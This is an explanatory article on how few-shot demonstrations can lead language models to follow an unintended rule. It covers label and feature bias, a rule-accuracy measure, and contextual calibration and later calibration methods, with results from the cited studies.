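# Prompt methods for preventing a language model from learning the wrong rule from examples

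## How examples in a prompt can teach the wrong rule

Few-shot prompting means giving a large language model a task by showing it worked examples, called demonstrations. The user writes several inputs with their answers, adds a new input without one, and lets the model continue the text. Researchers call the model's adjustment to the demonstrations in-context learning because it happens entirely within the prompt, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A prompt with no examples is a zero-shot prompt.

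*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) divides a prompt with examples into a format, a set of examples and an order for them. In the paper's sample sentiment task, "Subpar acting." is labeled Negative, "Beautiful film." is labeled Positive, and "Amazing." comes last with its label left blank.

Getting an answer out of the model takes one more step. A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token it computes a probability for everything in its vocabulary. To turn it into a classifier, the user stops at the empty slot and compares only the label words, the words that stand for the classes. If "Positive" is more probable there than "Negative", the answer is Positive. In symbols,

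$$f(x) = \arg\max_y \; p\big(v(y) \mid c(D, x)\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $c(D,x)$ is the prompt built from them and the new input $x$, and $v(y)$ is the label word for class $y$. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to state a rule, so an observer has to infer the rule from the pattern of answers.

This description fits the newest commercial models less well. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, several of them have a reasoning mode that users cannot switch off, so a label may come only after some reasoning. For classification, the guide recommends features that restrict the reply to a fixed list of labels. The choice of label still depends on the examples, but the user no longer gets it by taking the most likely next token after the prompt.

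### The film and restaurant case

Suppose a prompt contains only favourable film reviews, labelled 1, and unfavourable restaurant reviews, labelled 0. The new input is a favourable restaurant review. The answer is 1 if the labels record sentiment, but 0 if they record topic. This case comes from an experiment by Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*.

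| Kind of review | Label in the prompt | Label by sentiment | Label by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, film | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfavourable, restaurant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Favourable, restaurant | absent | 1 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, film | absent | 0 | 1 |

Sentiment and topic are each a rule here, meaning a function from inputs to labels that the examples could illustrate. The intended rule is the one the writer of the prompt has in mind. The prompt is ambiguous because at least two rules fit its examples equally well but give different labels to some new inputs. A labeled review from either of the bottom two rows is a disambiguating example, because the two rules give the review different labels and only one of them matches the label shown.

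*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of ambiguous input. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task of finding the phone's owner is clear, but "her" could refer to either person. In the film case, each review is clear but the task is uncertain.

It is tempting to think that more examples would settle the matter. They would if they came at random from all four kinds of review. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Take $m$ possible inputs, of which the intended rule and a rival disagree on $d$. The chance that the rival fits all $n$ randomly drawn examples and then gives the wrong answer on the new input is

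$$\frac{d}{m} \cdot \frac{\binom{m-d}{n}}{\binom{m-1}{n}}.$$

The left-hand factor is the chance that the new input is one of the $d$ on which the rules differ. The right-hand factor is the chance that none of the examples, drawn from the remaining $m-1$ inputs, is one of the others on which they differ. If the four kinds of review are equally common and there are many of each, the product is close to $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$, which is about 3% with four examples and less than one in 100,000 with sixteen.

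But the prompt in the film case draws only from the top two of the table's four kinds of review, where sentiment and topic always give the same label. A hundred more reviews of those kinds would still fit both rules equally well. Formal guarantees for in-context learning also depend on demonstrations that distinguish the rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) proves that a model's error can shrink exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, assuming that any two tasks generate demonstrations with different distributions. The film case violates this assumption because sentiment and topic generate identical distributions over these two kinds of review.

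When a prompt fits more than one rule, the rule the model follows is its default rule. In at least some settings, this default is quite predictable. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 strings of bits whose labels fitted both a simple rule (copy the first bit) and a more complex one (take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits). GPT-4 consistently followed the simple rule.

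People also have default rules, which may differ from the model's. Tamkin and colleagues asked people to label sentences that each had two properties. The instruction had its key word blanked out, and the two examples could not show which property determined the label. For most properties, participants did about as well as chance. When the property was negation (whether a sentence had "may" or "may not"), they were right every time, but the models showed no such tendency. Many ambiguous prompts probably arise this way, because the rule seems too obvious to the writer to spell out.

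### Label bias and feature bias

A model can get the favourable restaurant review wrong for two unrelated reasons.

Label bias is a model's tendency to favor certain answers regardless of the input. It can arise because a label appears often in the prompt, appears near the end of it, or is a common word in the training data. Zhao and colleagues showed this bias in GPT-3 by using "N/A", which has no content to judge, as the final input in their sentiment prompt. An unbiased model would give each label equal probability, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%.

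Feature bias is a preference for one property of the input over another when both predict the labels equally well. For example, a model has a feature bias towards sentiment if it gives the restaurant review the label 1 because the review is favourable, even though topic fits the examples equally well.

Label bias and feature bias can each occur alone. A model that answers 1 to every review after the film prompt has extreme label bias, but it has no preference between sentiment and topic, since it uses neither. Another model might always follow sentiment, split evenly between 1 and 0 when given "N/A", and answer 1 exactly as often as the sentiment rule requires over a mixed batch of reviews. It has no label bias but total feature bias. If the writer intended topic, this model gets every favourable restaurant review wrong, and measuring its lean towards 1 or 0 would not reveal why.

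The two imaginary models also give the same answer, 1, to the same favourable restaurant review. One query therefore cannot tell the faults apart.

Newer models still show label bias. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They took whichever of "Yes" and "No" scored higher as the verdict, and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. With three Yes examples and one No, the judge accepted 86.0% of 200 answers on one dataset, where the human consensus was 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. With one Yes and three No, it accepted 58.0%. On a second dataset, its acceptance rate was 19.5 points above the human rate with mostly Yes examples and close to the human rate with mostly No examples.

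The judge therefore leaned in only one direction, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to its existing tendency to say yes. The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because they tested only one set of examples for each direction of skew, and the Yes-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. A side comparison with single examples suggests that the labels caused the lean, though the effect there was smaller, at 5 to 7 points.

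### Rule accuracy

To measure feature bias one needs a test on which the rules come apart. Rule accuracy, which Si and colleagues call h-accuracy, is the share of disambiguating test inputs on which the model's answer matches a given rule $h$:

$$\text{rule accuracy}(h) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{test}}$ contains only inputs on which the two rules being compared disagree. In the film example, these inputs are favourable restaurant reviews and unfavourable film reviews.

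The restriction matters because an input on which the rules agree doesn't show which one the model is using. Suppose half of a test set consisted of favourable film reviews and unfavourable restaurant reviews, like those in the prompt. A model that always followed topic would match sentiment on that half, so its sentiment accuracy would be 0.5 instead of the 0 it would get if the rules disagreed on every input. If the whole test looked like the prompt, the model would score 1 on both rules.

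With two rules and two labels, the two accuracies add up to 1, because the rules give different labels on every disambiguating input and the model's answer matches exactly one rule. This holds only if the model answers with one of the two labels. Some of the older models that Tamkin and colleagues tested replied with a stray letter such as Z, which matches neither rule. Comparing only the label words, as in the procedure above, prevents this.

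The figure of 0.5 means no preference only if the test is balanced, with as many favourable restaurant reviews as unfavourable film reviews. Let $p$ be the share of the favourable restaurant reviews that the model labels 1, and $q$ the share of the unfavourable film reviews that it labels 1. On a balanced test,

$$\text{sentiment accuracy} = \frac{p + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}.$$

A model that pays no attention to the difference between the two kinds of review has $p = q$ and scores 0.5, whether it tosses a coin or always answers 1. The share of all answers that are 1 is $(p+q)/2$, and a lean towards that label shows up there. Four imaginary models make the difference plain:

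| Model's behaviour | $p$ | $q$ | Sentiment accuracy | Topic accuracy | Share of answers that are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Follows sentiment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Follows topic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leans to sentiment and to 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The measure is misleading without the balance. If 80% of the test inputs were favourable restaurant reviews, the model that always answers 1 would reach a sentiment accuracy of 0.8 and appear to be classifying by sentiment.

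Even with balance, a strong label bias can hide a feature bias. If a model gives the label 1 a probability of 0.95 on favourable restaurant reviews and 0.60 on unfavourable film reviews, it answers 1 to both and scores 0.5, although its probabilities track sentiment. Si and colleagues therefore shuffled their demonstrations and corrected for label bias before they measured anything. A score of 0.5 could also mean that the model follows a third rule, such as one based on the length of the review. In the film and restaurant case, the original GPT-3 had a sentiment accuracy of 56.1%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference between the two features, and a later version trained to follow instructions had 92.4%.

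### Why users meet the problem

Si and colleagues used sixteen examples in their prompts, at a time when prompt length was a hard limit. Current models accept far longer prompts, but the habit of using few examples has persisted. Anthropic recommended three to five in a June 2026 edition of its guide, and Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* warns that too many can make a model stick too closely to them. Three to five examples cannot rule out many rival rules. Tamkin and colleagues point out that with one example per class, it is impossible to tell which of two properties that differ between the examples determines the class. More examples help only if the two properties do not always occur together.

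In real examples, an incidental feature often occurs together with a label. A shop assistant who pastes in five customer messages and marks the urgent ones may not notice that all the urgent ones were short or came from the same region. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys studies in which models relied on such patterns. A label may go with particular words, a writing style, or a kind of thing. If the unfavourable examples happen to mention cities and the favourable ones countries, the model may label a new sentence about a city unfavourable. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites later work by Schoch and Ji in which models tied labels to the length of the input instead of its meaning.

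Song and colleagues found little sign in the literature up to 2024 that bigger models were safer. Several studies found that bigger models exploited such regularities more, perhaps because they are better at picking up any mapping the examples contain. Developers still seem concerned about the problem. Google Cloud tells users to always include clear instructions with their examples, because a model might otherwise pick up "unintended patterns", and Anthropic tells them to vary the examples for the same reason.

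This fault can go unnoticed for a long time because the intended rule and the accidental one give the same answers as long as the inputs resemble the examples. Errors begin when the two rules give different answers for an input, such as the first favourable restaurant review.

There are four common remedies. Contextual calibration reduces label bias by measuring the model's bias towards each label on a content-free input and dividing it out of the scores on real inputs. Adding counterfactual or deliberately varied examples, such as a favourable restaurant review with the label 1, breaks up the regularity. Explanations attached to the examples give the reason for each label, such as "the review is favourable, so the answer is 1". A written task description states the intended rule, usually at the top of the prompt.

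## Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration corrects label bias after the model has scored the labels, without changing the examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2021, after noticing how much GPT-3's accuracy depended on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. They gave the smallest GPT-3 they had, with 2.7 billion parameters, four labelled sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, and tried them in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. With two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

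Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale. A scale that reads 200 grams when empty needs zeroing before use, and their method similarly looks for what the language model predicts when the input has no content. The name can mislead because "calibration" in machine learning usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time (Wang, 2023, *Calibration in Deep Learning*).

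### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues traced the swings in accuracy to three kinds of label bias.

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to favor answers that occur often in the prompt. In one test, GPT-3 saw four completed statements of fact, such as where a person was born, and then completed more. It repeated one of those four answers 50.2% of the time, although that was correct only 24.7% of the time. The same bias can make one example worse than none. On DBPedia, which sorts articles into fourteen topics, the small GPT-3's average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating the only label it had seen.

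Recency bias is a tendency to favor answers that appear near the end of the prompt. It can outweigh the effect of the more common answer. When three of the four examples were Positive but the last was Negative, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were Negative.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that were frequent in its training data. On DBPedia, where all fourteen topics are equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often GPT-3 predicted each topic name correlated with the name's frequency in Google's word counts (r = 0.67).

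Later work has qualified two of these findings. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, varied the mix of labels across 197 two-label tasks with eight examples each, using open models of 7 to 13 billion weights. Label bias barely grew until one label had at most one example. The large swings in the video-question judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since it also had only one example of its rarer label. On common tokens, Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models of 8 to 9 billion weights with 20 pairs of label words. They looked for label collapse, where a model gives nearly every input the same label. When one word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, models collapsed toward the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases. The label a model favored before seeing any examples was a better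 predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases. Models do have built-in preferences among label words, but these have to be measured on the model itself because word counts don't reliably predict them.

Together, the three biases usually push all the model's scores in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 rated most reviews as probably Positive, including many negative ones. The usual cut-off of 50% therefore produced many false positives, but a cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The scores did separate the good reviews from the bad ones, and only the cut-off was wrong. However, finding the 68% cut-off required a set of labelled reviews, which someone with only four examples doesn't have.

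### The procedure

Contextual calibration estimates where the line should go without any further labelled data:

1. Keep the prompt exactly as it is, with the same format, examples and order.
2. Put a content-free input, such as "N/A", where the new input would go.
3. Record the probability the model gives each label word, rescaled so that they add up to 1.
4. For each real input, divide each label's probability by the recorded one.
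5. Choose the label with the largest result.

In symbols,

$$\hat{q} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \mathrm{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the list of label probabilities for the real input and $\hat{p}_{\text{cf}}$ is the list for the content-free one. $W$ is a square matrix with $1/\hat{p}_{\text{cf}}$ for each label along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by $W$ just performs the division in step 4. The softmax function turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. It keeps their order, so it has no effect on which label wins. The content-free input itself comes out with 1 for every label before the softmax, and so with equal scores after it.

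Take the sentiment prompt on which "N/A" scored 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative. Suppose a new review scores 58% Positive. Without calibration the answer is Positive. With it, Positive gets 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and Negative gets 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer becomes Negative. A review that scores 70% Positive keeps its label, with 1.13 against 0.79. If $p$ is the probability of Positive, the calibrated answer is Positive when

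$$\frac{p}{0.618} > \frac{1-p}{0.382}, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.618.$$

Calibration moves the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%, the model's score for "N/A". With more than two labels there is no single cut-off, but the same logic applies. The method picks the label whose probability is the largest multiple of its probability for the content-free input.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores of three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string, and the placeholder that some models use for a hidden word. The measurement applies to only one prompt, because changing the examples or their order changes the model's bias toward certain labels. Each prompt therefore needs one small extra batch of queries, however many inputs follow. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline. It makes one content-free query for each label order and sets a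 tiny minimum on the recorded probabilities to avoid dividing by zero.

The method needs access to the label probabilities, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text. It also uses only the first token of each answer. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* points out that the method therefore corrects a label such as "Abbreviation" based on "Ab" alone.

### Results on GPT-3 and GPT-2

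Zhao and colleagues tested six classification datasets: SST-2, DBPedia, AGNews (four news topics), TREC (six question types), and two on whether one text follows from another, CB (three labels) and RTE (two labels). For each number of examples, they drew five random sets of examples without balancing the labels. The table gives average accuracy (%) before and after calibration for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models.

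| Dataset | Weights | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 2.7bn | 44.7 → 63.2 | 33.0 → 59.6 | 43.3 → 71.1 | 50.8 → 72.7 |
| AGNews | 175bn | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| TREC | 2.7bn | 31.0 → 38.8 | 24.3 → 36.8 | 25.8 → 38.6 | 29.3 → 44.3 |
| TREC | 175bn | 47.4 → 57.4 | 57.7 → 75.7 | 60.2 → 69.7 | 45.6 → 66.9 |
| CB | 2.7bn | 44.6 → 50.0 | 33.8 → 33.0 | 43.5 → 54.2 | 43.9 → 53.0 |
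| CB | 175bn | 30.4 → 48.2 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 45.2 → 60.7 | 59.6 → 65.0 |
| RTE | 2.7bn | 44.8 → 49.5 | 49.6 → 50.4 | 44.0 → 54.5 | 49.2 → 54.8 |
| RTE | 175bn | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
| SST-2 | 2.7bn | 57.2 → 71.4 | 67.3 → 79.1 | 59.1 → 79.9 | 54.0 → 82.0 |
| SST-2 | 175bn | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| DBPedia | 2.7bn | 36.0 → 38.7 | 25.9 → 61.6 | 61.0 → 66.0 | 72.6 → 74.8 |
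| DBPedia | 175bn | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |

Calibration raised accuracy in 43 of the 48 comparisons and lowered it in four, by at most 0.8 points. The paper's headline claim is a gain of up to 30.0 points, but in its table the large model gained 37.7 points on DBPedia with no examples. On AGNews, also with no examples, the calibrated small model reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 43.9% for the uncalibrated large model.

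The method did little in two situations. On SST-2 with examples, the large model was already right more than 93% of the time, so there was hardly any bias left to remove. On RTE, the large model's accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.7 points, and the small model's gains only brought it to between 50% and 55%, about the same as guessing between two labels. A better cut-off cannot help much if the model's scores barely separate the classes.

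Calibration also helped the large model less when the prompt included examples. The large model's average gain from calibration across the six datasets fell from 16.6 points with no examples to 5.9 with eight, while the small model's rose from 8.9 to 13.6.

Calibration generally helped less when the model had to write an answer instead of choosing a label. The largest drop in the GPT-3 results was on one of these writing tasks, extracting the departure day from a flight request, where the accuracy of a 13-billion-weight model with one example fell from 97.9% to 95.5%. GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model, also improved on most tasks, but with no examples its accuracy on CB fell from 44.6% to 17.9%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing. GPT-2's classification accuracy fell only when the prompt had no examples or one.

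Calibration also made accuracy depend less on which examples the user picked. With four examples on AGNews, the large model's standard deviation across the five sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3, and on CB from 19.4 to 6.7. The deviation sometimes rose instead, as it did for the small model on TREC with eight examples, from 8.0 to 11.4. Across fifteen wordings of the SST-2 prompt, calibration raised average accuracy and narrowed the spread. Zhao and colleagues noted that this reduces the need for prompt engineering but doesn't remove it, since some prompts remained better than others.

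"Calibrate Before Use" compares the estimated correction with the best correction of the same form found using labelled validation data. The two were close on AGNews, which is quite a strong result for a method that uses no labels beyond those in the prompt, although it comes from one dataset.

### The choice of content-free input

Many strings could stand in for "nothing to judge". Zhao and colleagues tried several, on SST-2 with one example and on AGNews with none.

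| Content-free input | AGNews accuracy (%) | SST-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of "N/A", hidden-word placeholder and empty string | 66.5 | 79.0 |
| Random letters and digits | 65.5 | 78.4 |
| Empty string | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| Random letters | 64.5 | 79.3 |
| "N/A" | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| Hidden-word placeholder | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| "the man." | 62.0 | 79.4 |
| "the" | 59.0 | 69.1 |
| "abc" | 57.3 | 77.5 |
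| No calibration | 48.5 | 66.5 |

Every content-free string tested beat no calibration on both SST-2 and AGNews, so the method doesn't depend on finding a lucky string. But the gain varied a lot. On SST-2, "the" added 2.6 points and "the man." added 12.9. "abc" did well on SST-2 but worst of all on AGNews. Someone without labelled data can't know in advance which string will work best. Zhao and colleagues chose the average of three strings because it did best on AGNews, then used it for every other dataset, so their AGNews figures may be slightly inflated.

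### When the labels should not score equally

The method assumes that the model should score every label equally when the input has no content, and that "N/A" is such an input, but either assumption can be false.

Equal scores are right only if the classes are equally common. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) states this condition and uses balanced test sets for that reason. Suppose one customer message in ten is urgent, and a model has correctly learned this, so it gives "N/A" a 10% chance of being urgent. It gives a new message a 20% chance. Dividing gives 0.20/0.10 = 2 for urgent and 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 for not urgent, so the calibrated answer is "urgent", although the model considers "not urgent" four times as likely. Calibration has treated an accurate base rate as a bias, because both affect the scores for "N/A" in the same way. SST-2 and DBPedia have balanced classes, so results on them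 could not show this problem.

"N/A" can also have its own meaning. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) calibrated GPT-J, an open 6-billion-weight model, on three sentiment datasets. Calibrating with "N/A" left the model leaning slightly more towards positive, and a longer string of "N/A"s made the lean worse. Random English words did not have this effect. One explanation is that the model treats "N/A" as a mildly negative review, so the correction pushes it too far towards positive.

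Contextual calibration, which estimates a prompt's bias by replacing the input with a placeholder such as "N/A", is less reliable when a task involves two pieces of text. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) examines QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Putting "N/A" in both slots gives the model two identical texts, which it tends to read as a match, so the measured bias mostly reflects the matching texts rather than the prompt. On PaLM 2-S, the smaller of two Google models in the main comparison, calibration cut accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%. The larger model improved from 64.7% to 69.7%, so identical texts can't fully explain the smaller model's loss. Averaged over thirteen tasks, most of which involve more than one text, the smaller model lost 3.8 points and the larger one gained 2.7.

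Contextual calibration can also fail in the opposite way, when words from the task's inputs cause a bias that "N/A" doesn't reveal. Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J random English words in a task that sorts tweets into "hate" and "neutral", and it had no preference between the labels. When they took the random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. They also tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, on three sets of tweets. With a task instruction in the prompt, calibration lowered its macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight, from 64.1 to 56.7.

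Instruction training generally seems to make the assumption less reliable. Reif and Schwartz tested ten versions of open models on 279 tasks and found that contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and that it substantially increased label bias in the instruction-trained versions. They suspect that these models rarely see placeholder strings during instruction training, so their responses to such strings poorly predict how they treat ordinary inputs.

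In more recent models, the effect of calibration depends on the kind of question. Bhatt and Ivanova tested Llama-3.1-8B with two worked examples in each prompt. Calibration raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes/no questions, but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points on four groups of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Before calibration, the model chose fairly evenly among A, B, C and D on the multiple-choice questions, and only 4% to 15% of its answers would have had to change to make the letters equally common. Calibration raised that share to 34% to 53%, introducing a bias where there had been little. The instruction-trained version of the same model lost at most 1.7 points.

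Guo and Yuan tested contextual calibration on the most extreme form of label bias. In 45 of their 86 test conditions, a model gave nearly every input the same label and its accuracy stayed near chance. Contextual calibration corrected 16 of these 45 cases. A later method, which measures the bias on real inputs, restored the balance between the labels in all 45.

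## Later calibration methods and what shifting label scores cannot change

Contextual calibration measures a prompt's lean towards each label on a dummy input. Most of its successors keep the correction and measure the lean somewhere else. With two labels, a single number describes the model's answer to an input $x$, the log-odds

$$s(x) = \log \frac{p(1 \mid x, D)}{p(0 \mid x, D)},$$

which is positive when the model prefers label 1 and negative when it prefers label 0. As Guo and Yuan point out, the methods they compared all reduce to one test: answer 1 when $s(x) > c$. Without calibration, $c$ is 0. With the prompt on which "N/A" scored 61.8% Positive, contextual calibration sets $c = \log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48$. The methods differ in where $c$ comes from.

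| Method | Reference point | Same for every query? | Needs, besides label probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Score for "N/A" or similar | Yes | Nothing |
| Domain-context | Average score for random words from the task's texts | Yes | Unlabelled texts |
| Batch | Average score over a batch of real inputs | Yes, within a batch | The batch |
| PMI, query version | Score for the same query without examples | No | One extra model call per query |
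| Surprise | Adjustment learned from the model's surprise at the examples' labels | Only if the examples are | Labelled training data |
| Normalized contextual | Content-free score of each whole label | Yes | Probabilities for every token of a label |
| In-context | Average score over the prompt's own examples | Yes | Nothing |

### Replacing the dummy input

Fei and colleagues proposed domain-context calibration to correct biases that "N/A" does not reveal, such as GPT-J's strong lean towards "hate" when given words from tweets. They pool the words of the unlabelled test texts and draw as many at random as an average text contains. These random words have the vocabulary of the task but no coherent message. They put the words where the input would go and average the label probabilities over many draws.

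Batch calibration drops dummy inputs. Zhou and colleagues instead average the model's log-probability for each label over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and subtract that average from each input's score. This takes no extra model calls, because the user needs the scores for those inputs anyway. About ten inputs were enough for good results. They compared the methods on thirteen tasks with one example per class. The table gives average accuracy (%).

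| Model | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

Random words worked better than "N/A" on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. On QNLI, the question-and-sentence task, they did better than "N/A" but still lowered the smaller model's score by 15.6 points. Zhou and colleagues suspect that chance relations between the scrambled texts and the examples skew the measurement.

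Batch calibration scored 12.0 points higher than contextual calibration on the smaller model and 3.3 points higher on the larger. The biggest difference was on CB, where the smaller model scored 29.6% with contextual calibration and 78.2% with batch calibration. But on two paraphrase tasks, QQP and MRPC, the larger model scored about 3 points lower with batch calibration than with no calibration.

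Batch calibration also assumes that the classes are equally common, so an unbalanced batch skews its predictions. Suppose a shop's batch contains only non-urgent messages, with log-odds of "urgent" spread evenly between −4 and −2. The method subtracts the average, −3, from each score, so it marks half of them urgent. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes a related correction and names the same assumption as its main limitation, adding that a handful of examples is too few to estimate the true class proportions.

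PMI methods are named after pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely one thing becomes given another. They score each label by the ratio of its probability with the examples to its probability without them. The original 2021 version uses a short phrase about the domain as its baseline, which is the same for every query. Guo and Yuan instead used the query itself with the examples removed, so the model answers 1 if the examples raised the log-odds of 1 for that query.

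*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for prompts that include different examples for each query, where a correction measured once goes out of date. The method uses probabilities that the model already computes as it reads the prompt. The surprise of an example's label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that label just before reading it. A label given probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one given probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30.

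In tests that added single examples to a fixed prompt on four two-label datasets, more surprising examples went with larger shifts in the model's bias towards their labels. A small recurrent network was then trained to read the sequence of surprises and output an adjustment for each label. Over eight datasets this improved on plain prompting by an average of 4.59% with Qwen2.5-3B and 3.54% with Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models from Alibaba. It never did worse than plain prompting, whereas contextual calibration repeated for each query sometimes did. But the network needs labelled training data, which few-shot prompting is supposed to make unnecessary.

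Labels of several tokens cause a different problem. A model's probability for a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long labels score lower. The usual fix, taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, overcorrects. Suppose "Sports" has probability 0.10, and a two-token label has 0.10 for its first token and 0.90 for its second, because the first makes the second nearly certain. The two-token label's product is 0.09, just below "Sports", but its geometric mean is 0.30, three times the probability of "Sports".

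*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* therefore takes the geometric mean and divides it by the same quantity for content-free inputs. With five examples per prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reached an average macro-F1 of 63.5 across eight datasets, against 54.2 for plain label probabilities and 15.4 for contextual calibration applied to whole labels. The last comparison overstates the new method's advantage, since contextual calibration was built for single tokens and failed on long labels, penalizing the short ones far too heavily. The new method beat the second-best method for each model by 6.9 to 8.8 points. It did worse than plain probabilities on AG News (78.0 against 83.8) and SST-5 (38.2 against 42.3), which have only four and five classes.

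### The limits of a threshold

If $c$ is the same for every query, changing it moves the threshold between the two answers but does not change which inputs score higher than others.

Suppose that, after the film and restaurant prompt, a model ranks new reviews mostly by sentiment and a little by topic, and gives them the log-odds in this table.

| Kind of review | $s(x)$ | Answer, $c=0$ | Answer, $c=2.5$ | Answer, $c=-1.5$ | Sentiment rule | Topic rule |
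|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, film | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Favourable, restaurant | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, film | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfavourable, restaurant | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To follow topic, the model would have to answer 0 to the favourable restaurant review and 1 to the unfavourable film review. No value of $c$ can produce both answers, because it would have to be at least 2 and also below −1. On the two middle rows, where the rules disagree, topic accuracy is 0 when $c=0$ and never rises above 0.5.

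Real reviews of the same kind get different scores, but the result still holds. Let $p$ and $q$ again be the shares of favourable restaurant reviews and unfavourable film reviews that the model labels 1. Topic accuracy on a balanced test is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{p-q}{2}$. Suppose favourable restaurant reviews tend to score higher, meaning that at least as large a share of them passes any cut-off. Then $p \geq q$ for every $c$, and topic accuracy cannot exceed 0.5. With more than two labels, a fixed correction adds a constant to each label's score, and the same argument applies to any two labels.

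Better calibration can even take the model further from the intended rule. In the earlier example, the model answers 1 to both kinds of disambiguating review, with a probability of 0.95 for the favourable restaurant reviews and 0.60 for the unfavourable film reviews, so the log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41. Batch calibration on an equal mix of the two kinds gives $c$ = 1.67, and the model then follows sentiment every time. Accuracy on these reviews rises from 0.5 to 1 if the writer meant sentiment, but falls from 0.5 to 0 if the writer meant topic. The correction worked equally well in both cases, because it only removed the lean towards 1 that had hidden the model's preference for sentiment.

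Some papers that propose calibration methods acknowledge this dependence on the ranking. According to *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, the model only has to rank most positive inputs above most negative ones, and the method then sets a one-dimensional threshold. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) treats this dependence as a defect, because no threshold does much better than guessing when the model ranks most negative inputs above most positive ones. Its alternative, Supervised Calibration, learns a scaling factor as well as a shift, and a negative factor reverses the ranking. In the paper's illustration, reversing the ranking raises accuracy from 50% to 80%.

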